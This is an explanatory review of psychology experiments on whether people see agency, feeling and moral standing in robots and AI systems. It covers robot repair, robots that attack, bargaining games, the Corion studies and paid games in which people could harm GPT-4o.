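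### Repairing a broken robot

If people assume that whoever is helped or harmed can feel it, then helping a machine should make it seem able to feel pleasure, just as harming it should make it seem able to feel pain. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this with 129 people in Japan, mostly around 20 years old. The participants read about HK-12, a humanlike housework robot belonging to a relative. The robot breaks down and waves its arms about meaninglessly. Depending on the version, either the reader or the relative then repairs it with a screwdriver or just moves it to the next room.

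Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it. The repair made no difference when the relative did it. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that people are more aware of their own good intentions than of someone else's, so they more readily see the robot as benefiting when they repair it themselves.

If the result is reliable, something about imagining oneself helping must matter. The difference can't be only that a repaired robot works and the other is still broken, because the relative's repair also fixed HK-12 and had no effect on the ratings. But the result may not be reliable, since it rests on one question about pleasure and an interaction with a p-value of .035.

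The effect on patiency as a whole was weaker and not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .087 among those who imagined acting). As with George, the clearest change was in the one feeling that the event brings to mind. People also rated HK-12 on all seven agency capacities from the 2007 survey. The article reports no test of whether helping changed those ratings, but the data are public, so researchers could check.

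### Robots that attack people

Typecasting also predicts that a robot will seem more like an agent and less able to feel if it hurts someone. Theories of dehumanisation predict instead that people will see less mind of any kind in such a robot, as they often do with human offenders.

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested these predictions in three experiments about a robot and an elderly man who falls. In the first, 125 people read that a care robot either attacked the man or failed to support him when he tripped. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of a robot that raised a club, reached out to help or did nothing. In the third, 129 people watched an animation of a robot or a human who either kicked the man in the back or ran to him and knelt down. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, calculated from the published F values.

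| Experiment | Effect of attacking on agency | Effect of attacking on patiency |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Lower than when it failed to help (0.47) | No significant difference |
| Pictures | No significant difference | Lower than for the helpful robot, similar to the passive one |
| Animations | Lower than for the helper (0.88) | Lower than for the helper (0.48) |

Attacking never raised ratings of agency. In the animations, it lowered ratings of both agency and patiency, for robots and humans alike. The two ratings also moved together in the description experiments.

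The pictures suggest that helping may raise patiency more than attacking lowers it. The robot that reached out to help averaged 3.39 for patiency, compared with 2.67 for the attacker and 2.42 for the robot that did nothing. Swiderska and Küster mention that the helpful robot may have looked afraid for the man, in which case its score partly reflects its facial expression.

The drop in agency may also come from the questions used to measure it, which were about whether the robot understands other people and whether it understands right from wrong. Someone who has just watched it kick an old man has good reason to answer no, whatever they think of its memory or planning. In the text experiment, people may have thought the robot was faulty, since they rated even the attack as mostly accidental (2.86 on a scale where 7 is "definitely intentional"). A fault would not explain the drop in the animations,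 where people rated the kick as highly intentional (6.30) but still saw less agency in whoever did it.

### Objections to typecasting, and some replies

*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) reports six studies in which people also saw less agency in humans who harm others. The result held after the researchers controlled for how likeable people found the person. It seemed to come mainly from what people inferred from the harmful act, and less from a wish to see the person punished. Khamitov and colleagues conclude that typecasting is wrong about harmful agents.

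A defender of typecasting can reply that many of these comparisons are unfair, because the theory counts both heroes and villains as agents and does not predict which should seem to have more agency. Testing it requires comparing a wrongdoer with someone who does nothing. Among the robot experiments, only the one with pictures included a robot that did nothing, and its perceived agency did not differ significantly from the attacker's. The reply works less well against Khamitov and colleagues' findings because, according to Swiderska and Küster, the harmful people in that research scored below neutral ones too.

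A defender of typecasting can also say that the theory is about blame and intention. People rated the attacking robot's behaviour as more intentional than the helpful or passive robot's, although they did not rate its agency any higher. The attacker had more agency if agency means acting on purpose, but an attack is evidence of little agency if the word means self-control and good judgement. This defence preserves part of the theory, but it also means that we can learn little from typecasting about agency in the sense of planning, memory and self-control.

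Replications have had many participants, but they haven't settled the matter. FORRT's *Moral typecasting* records one success, in a large 2018 project called Many Labs 2. People held an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult, with a d of 0.95 compared with 0.80 in the original study. This result is very reliable, but almost any theory would predict it, so it doesn't show that seeing someone as a victim makes them seem less of an agent.

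In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao set out to repeat more of the original work, criticising the original studies for having too few participants and measuring responses with a single question. The claim that typecasting works equally for good and bad acts also needed fuller testing. Kindness towards machines shows why, since the flower had no clear effect and the repair worked only for people who imagined doing it themselves.

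### One feeling or a whole mind?

The evidence on machines suggests that suffering harm only slightly raises their perceived capacity for pain, which is one part of patiency. Helping may similarly raise the perceived capacity for pleasure. The two larger studies of George did not support Ward and colleagues' stronger claim that people see more mind in general in a harmed robot. The burned faces are the best evidence that patiency as a whole can rise, but most of that rise came from the human face.

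This is consistent with the finding that describing a machine as able to feel also makes it seem more able to act. The stabbing raised George's pain ratings by only about 0.4 points, so any resulting rise in agency should have been small. If agency rose about 15% as much as perceived ability to feel, as it did for Corion, George's agency would have risen by 0.06 points, far too little to detect. In Lee and colleagues' negotiation the figure was about 88%, which would imply a rise of more than 0.3 points, and the George studies make a rise that large unlikely.

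The comparison is rough because pain is only one feeling, and George's other perceived feelings hardly changed. Seeing George as in pain could also have slightly raised its perceived agency, while seeing it as a victim slightly lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out. To separate these effects, researchers could describe the same injury as either an attack or an accident, and ask about planning and memory separately from blame. An accident would still suggest that the robot might be in pain, but without a wrongdoer to make it a victim.

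## Can a machine be wronged if it is seen as capable but unfeeling?

Suppose a porter wipes a hospital robot's memory for a laugh. The robot had learned its way around the building and set its priorities on its own, but it feels nothing. The porter has clearly wronged the hospital, which now has to retrain the robot. Whether people think he has also wronged the robot depends on whether they extend moral concern to something that can act but not feel.

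The simplest theory is that it can't. On this view, the ability to plan makes something open to blame, but only the ability to feel gives it a claim to moral concern. The 2007 survey roughly fits this, since reluctance to harm a character was closely related to patiency and only weakly to agency. Theriault and Young contrast this tradition with a rival account in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, where Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue that people judge moral standing by two independent cues: the capacity for pain and pleasure, and the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. Ladak, Harris and Anthis report in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* that people in these experiments thought it more wrong to harm an alien species if it was intelligent. The effect was clearest in abstract cases that arouse little empathy, and questionnaires about machines usually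 present such cases.

If people show more concern for a machine that seems capable, they may suspect that a clever machine can feel after all, or they may be thinking of what it would cost to replace. For people to think that a capable but unfeeling machine can be wronged, some concern must remain once these reasons are set aside.

### Lottery tickets for an unfeeling robot

The table shows the average number of lottery tickets, out of 20, that people gave the robot in Lee and colleagues' dictator game, where the robot could not reject the split.

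| Robot | Feels nothing | Feels |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot reason | 3.96 | 7.90 |
| Reasons | 6.62 | 6.06 |

A robot that could not reason received almost twice the share of tickets if it could feel, but feeling made no clear difference for a robot that could reason. An unfeeling robot received about 2.7 more tickets if it could reason (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 5.2), while a feeling robot received about 1.8 fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. Because these opposite differences nearly cancel out, reasoning had no significant main effect, even though it seems to have helped the robot that could not feel.

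That robot did well even by human standards. Lee and colleagues cite a review in which people playing this game gave away 28% on average, equivalent to 5.6 tickets. But giving tickets away cost participants very little, because all 202 of them were competing for a single $10 prize, which made each ticket worth well under a cent. It is also unclear what participants thought a robot would do with the money.

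In Oudah and colleagues' dictator game, by contrast, participants gave more money to a robot that could feel, whether or not it could plan. Both experiments had only about 40 or 50 people per robot, so the interaction in Lee and colleagues' game needs to be replicated with more people.

In the ultimatum game, reasoning raised offers from 8.63 tickets to 10.04 and feeling raised them from 8.35 to 10.32. This is weaker evidence of concern for the robot, because even a selfish player has reason to offer more if the robot might reject an unfair deal.

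### Moral standing after bargaining

After bargaining, people answered five questions about the robot's moral standing on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions included how wrong it would be to harm the robot and how much it deserved compassion and fairness. In the games study, reasoning raised the average from 3.62 to 4.23, and feeling raised it from 3.65 to 4.20. In the negotiation study, only feeling had a significant effect, raising the average from 3.08 to 4.03.

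The games result contradicts the simplest theory, unless people gave the reasoning robot more standing only because they thought it could feel. The description of reasoning raised perceived patiency a little under half as much as the description of feeling did. If moral standing rose in proportion to perceived patiency, this would explain about 0.26 of the 0.61 points that reasoning added. This rough estimate leaves more than half of the effect unexplained.

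Some of the rest may be about money, because the descriptions made the reasoning robots sound more advanced and people may have thought they would cost more to replace. Lee and colleagues also asked how important it would be to protect the robot if it became obsolete, and people might want to preserve an advanced machine as they would a historic aeroplane. The question about compassion and fairness is harder to read as a question about property, but Lee and colleagues report only the average of all five answers, so we can't examine the answers to that question separately.

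Lee and colleagues suggest that a machine's moral standing depends more on whether it is seen as able to feel when an exchange is complex, because people spend longer acting against the machine and come to see it as a moral patient. But the data do not establish that the two studies differ in this way. The test statistic for reasoning in the negotiation implies an effect of less than about 0.3 points in either direction, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true effect could be close to the 0.61 points found in the games.

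In both studies, feeling also made people identify more closely with the robot, but reasoning did not. So any standing the unfeeling robot gained from reasoning probably did not come from people identifying with it.

### What autonomy did for Corion

The experiments on Corion, the imaginary assistant, had far more participants. Pauketat and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with six statements about treatment (for example, that robots and AIs deserve respect) and three about fairness (for example, that considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs).

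Reading only about Corion's autonomy raised people's agreement with the treatment statements by 0.44 standard deviations and with the fairness statements by 0.33. Reading only about its sentience raised agreement by 0.24 and 0.26, respectively, and the effect on the treatment statements was not quite statistically significant. But people who read only about autonomy also assumed that Corion could feel a good deal, so this does not show that they cared about a machine they saw as unfeeling.

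The fourth experiment is a better test because every participant read about both capacities. We can estimate from the published test statistics how many standard deviations more concern each version of the Corion produced than the version with neither capacity.

| Version of Corion | Treatment | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous only | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sentient only | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Autonomous and sentient | 0.52 | 0.42 |

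Autonomy alone produced almost as much concern as sentience alone, and having both produced little more than having either one. The evidence for feeling was slightly stronger in the third experiment, where the Corion with both capacities produced significantly more concern about its treatment than the one that was only autonomous, but not significantly more than the one that was only sentient.

Pauketat and colleagues argue that perceived sentience helps to explain why autonomy increased concern. It probably explains little of the effect in the fourth experiment, where autonomy raised perceived sentience only about a tenth as much as the sentience description did. If concern had risen in proportion to perceived sentience, autonomy alone would have added about 0.04 standard deviations of concern about treatment, a tenth of the estimated effect. But concern need not rise in proportion. People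 who were certain that a machine feels nothing may become much more careful once they think it might feel something, because even a slight chance of causing suffering is a good reason for care.

The materials may also have favored the autonomous Corion. The unfair overtime in the story seems worse if Corion has its own plans for the evening. One treatment statement calls it wrong to damage robots and AIs physically "without their consent", and only something with a will of its own can consent. People may therefore have thought of overriding a machine's choices, which can be wrong even if the machine feels no pain.

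*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) measures moral concern partly with a statement about this kind of wrong, forcing a robot into decisions against its will. But it averages the answers to that statement with answers about harm, death and exploitation, and the robot it describes is mentally indistinguishable from a human. The results therefore can't show whether people would object to coercing a robot that feels nothing.

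The Corion results also don't show whether Corion itself can be wronged, because the statements were about robots and AIs in general. Reading about one autonomous assistant made people more protective of the whole category, but nobody rated how wrong it would be to mistreat that assistant.

### Agency and concern for real systems

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* avoids this problem because it asked people to rate the moral patiency of real AIs by name. A regression on the 14 AIs estimated that, among AIs seen as equally able to feel, ten extra points of perceived agency went with 2.0 extra points of moral patiency. Among AIs seen as equally capable, ten extra points of perceived feeling went with 4.3 extra points of moral patiency.

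Each point of perceived feeling added more than twice as much to predicted moral patiency as each point of perceived agency. But people see so little feeling in AIs that agency can still add as much overall. Roomba's feeling score of about 5 adds roughly 2 points to its predicted moral patiency, while its agency score of at least 22 adds at least 4. By the same equation, a machine that scored 40 for agency and 0 for feeling would score about 25 out of 100 for moral patiency. That is 8 points more than a machine that scored 0 for both, but well below an ant's score.

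In a model covering all 26 entities, ten more points of agency went with about 2.5 more points of moral patiency for AIs and 1.3 for everything else. The link may be weaker for the other entities partly because toddlers get a great deal of concern despite their modest agency. A river also scored high on moral patiency with almost no agency or feeling, so people can think it wrong to harm something without seeing a mind in it. The corporation, which people rated as highly capable but barely able to feel, scored higher on moral patiency than every AI, perhaps because harming a company also harms its employees.

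These regressions cannot show that agency causes concern. Someone fond of Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, may give it high ratings for everything. Most AIs also scored close to zero for feeling, so the agency ratings may partly reflect a vague sense that an AI has a mind, which people would not describe in terms of pain or pleasure.

Perceived agency and feeling together accounted for only 18% of the variance in the AIs' moral patiency. Having a body may account for some of the rest, since the four highest scorers, Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla, all have one. The ratings may also reflect objections to damaging someone's property, although a supplementary analysis suggested this was unlikely.

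### Which abilities matter most

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak and colleagues tested which features of artificial beings make people concerned about harming them. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between profiles made up of many features. In each of 13 rounds, 1,163 Americans read about two artificial beings and chose the one it would be more wrong to harm. The study varied 11 features at random, and each person saw seven of them.

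The table covers ten of the features. For most, it shows how much more often people chose a being that had the feature "to a great extent" than one that did not have it at all.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 16 |
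| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Acts autonomously | 11 |
| Uses human language | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | 8 |

The remaining feature was the being's purpose. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one made for companionship.

The 2007 scheme counts both moral judgement and recognising emotions as agency, so the strongest effects involved agency as well as feeling. But the abilities that would most increase concern for a machine are mostly ones that people doubt it has, such as telling right from wrong. People might feel more concern for the hospital robot if it seemed to care whether patients get their medicine than if it found a faster route to the pharmacy.

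Ladak and colleagues deliberately described behaviour instead of inner states, so their beings "express" emotions but are not explicitly said to feel them. Some readers may have taken the expression as a sign of feeling and others as a performance. This wording may also explain why avoiding damage, which seems to suggest pain, mattered less than expected, since people can see a robot vacuum cleaner avoid falling downstairs without thinking that a fall would hurt it.

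The features did not interact systematically, so a capable being gained about as much from expressing emotions as a less capable one did. In the Corion experiments, the second capacity added little, possibly because only the conjoint experiment forced a choice. Someone who thinks two beings deserve almost the same concern still has to pick one, so a second capacity can decide the choice even if it adds very little.

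Participants had to choose between the two beings, so the percentages measure which one they favoured, not how much they cared about it. Even participants who thought it could never be wrong to harm an artificial being made broadly similar choices to everyone else. The experiment therefore shows what makes harming one machine seem worse than harming another, but not whether people think either machine can be wronged.

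### Capable of harm

The importance of moral judgement and cooperation suggests that people care about what a machine would do with its abilities. Piazza and colleagues made a similar point about animals in 2014, finding in four studies that people grant less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, regardless of how intelligent the animals seem or how much they seem to feel. The effect came from the disposition itself rather than the animal's ability to act on it, and people were mainly concerned about danger to humans.

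Agency matters more to moral standing in research on harmful people. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports that people who did harm lost moral standing in all six studies, and that lower perceived agency statistically accounted for the loss. If the same is true of machines, a robot that hurts someone could lose standing both because it seems dangerous and because it seems to have poor judgement.

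Agency could therefore both help and hurt a machine. Autonomy increased concern for AIs in the Corion experiments, but it also made people see AIs as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did not make AIs seem more harmful in the two experiments that varied both capacities. Autonomy might increase concern more if people were sure that the machine was friendly, but none of the experiments varied Corion's intentions.

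### Concern that costs something

Most of this evidence consists of opinions, and it is easy to say that a robot deserves respect. Moral dilemmas are a harder test because saving one being means sacrificing another. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Radboud University's account of research by Sari Nijssen and colleagues, reports that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save anonymous humans if they had read that it had its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. This suggests that people can give a robot moral value even when human lives are at stake. But the dilemmas were imaginary, and because the description combined thinking with feeling, the result does not show whether thinking alone would have been enough.

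Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested how people treat physical robots. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports that people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable, and that intelligence also affected how destructively they treated robots. Ladak and colleagues add that in one of these experiments people were following an experimenter's instructions to destroy the robot. These experiments are some of the most direct evidence that perceived agency changes what people do. However, people may hesitate to smash a clever robot because it seems a waste, or because they suspect that a robot clever enough to respond to them might also feel the blows.

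Researchers can measure such reluctance by offering people money to harm an AI. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds of a game with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round they could harm it for a small bonus or refrain. It vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. They harmed it in only 1.4 rounds on average, although they generally doubted that AIs can suffer. *Reluctance to Harm AI* describes a similar game with 394 people, in which ChatGPT said it could suffer and responded to harm with long descriptions of pain.

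People may therefore give up money to spare a machine that they would rate as unfeeling in a survey. Some may have thought that avoiding a small chance of suffering mattered more than the bonus. Others may have acted for their own sake, because they found the descriptions unpleasant to read or preferred being thanked. Because the AI responded to harm with displays of pain, the games do not show whether anyone would give up money to spare a machine that calmly objected to having its plans ruined.
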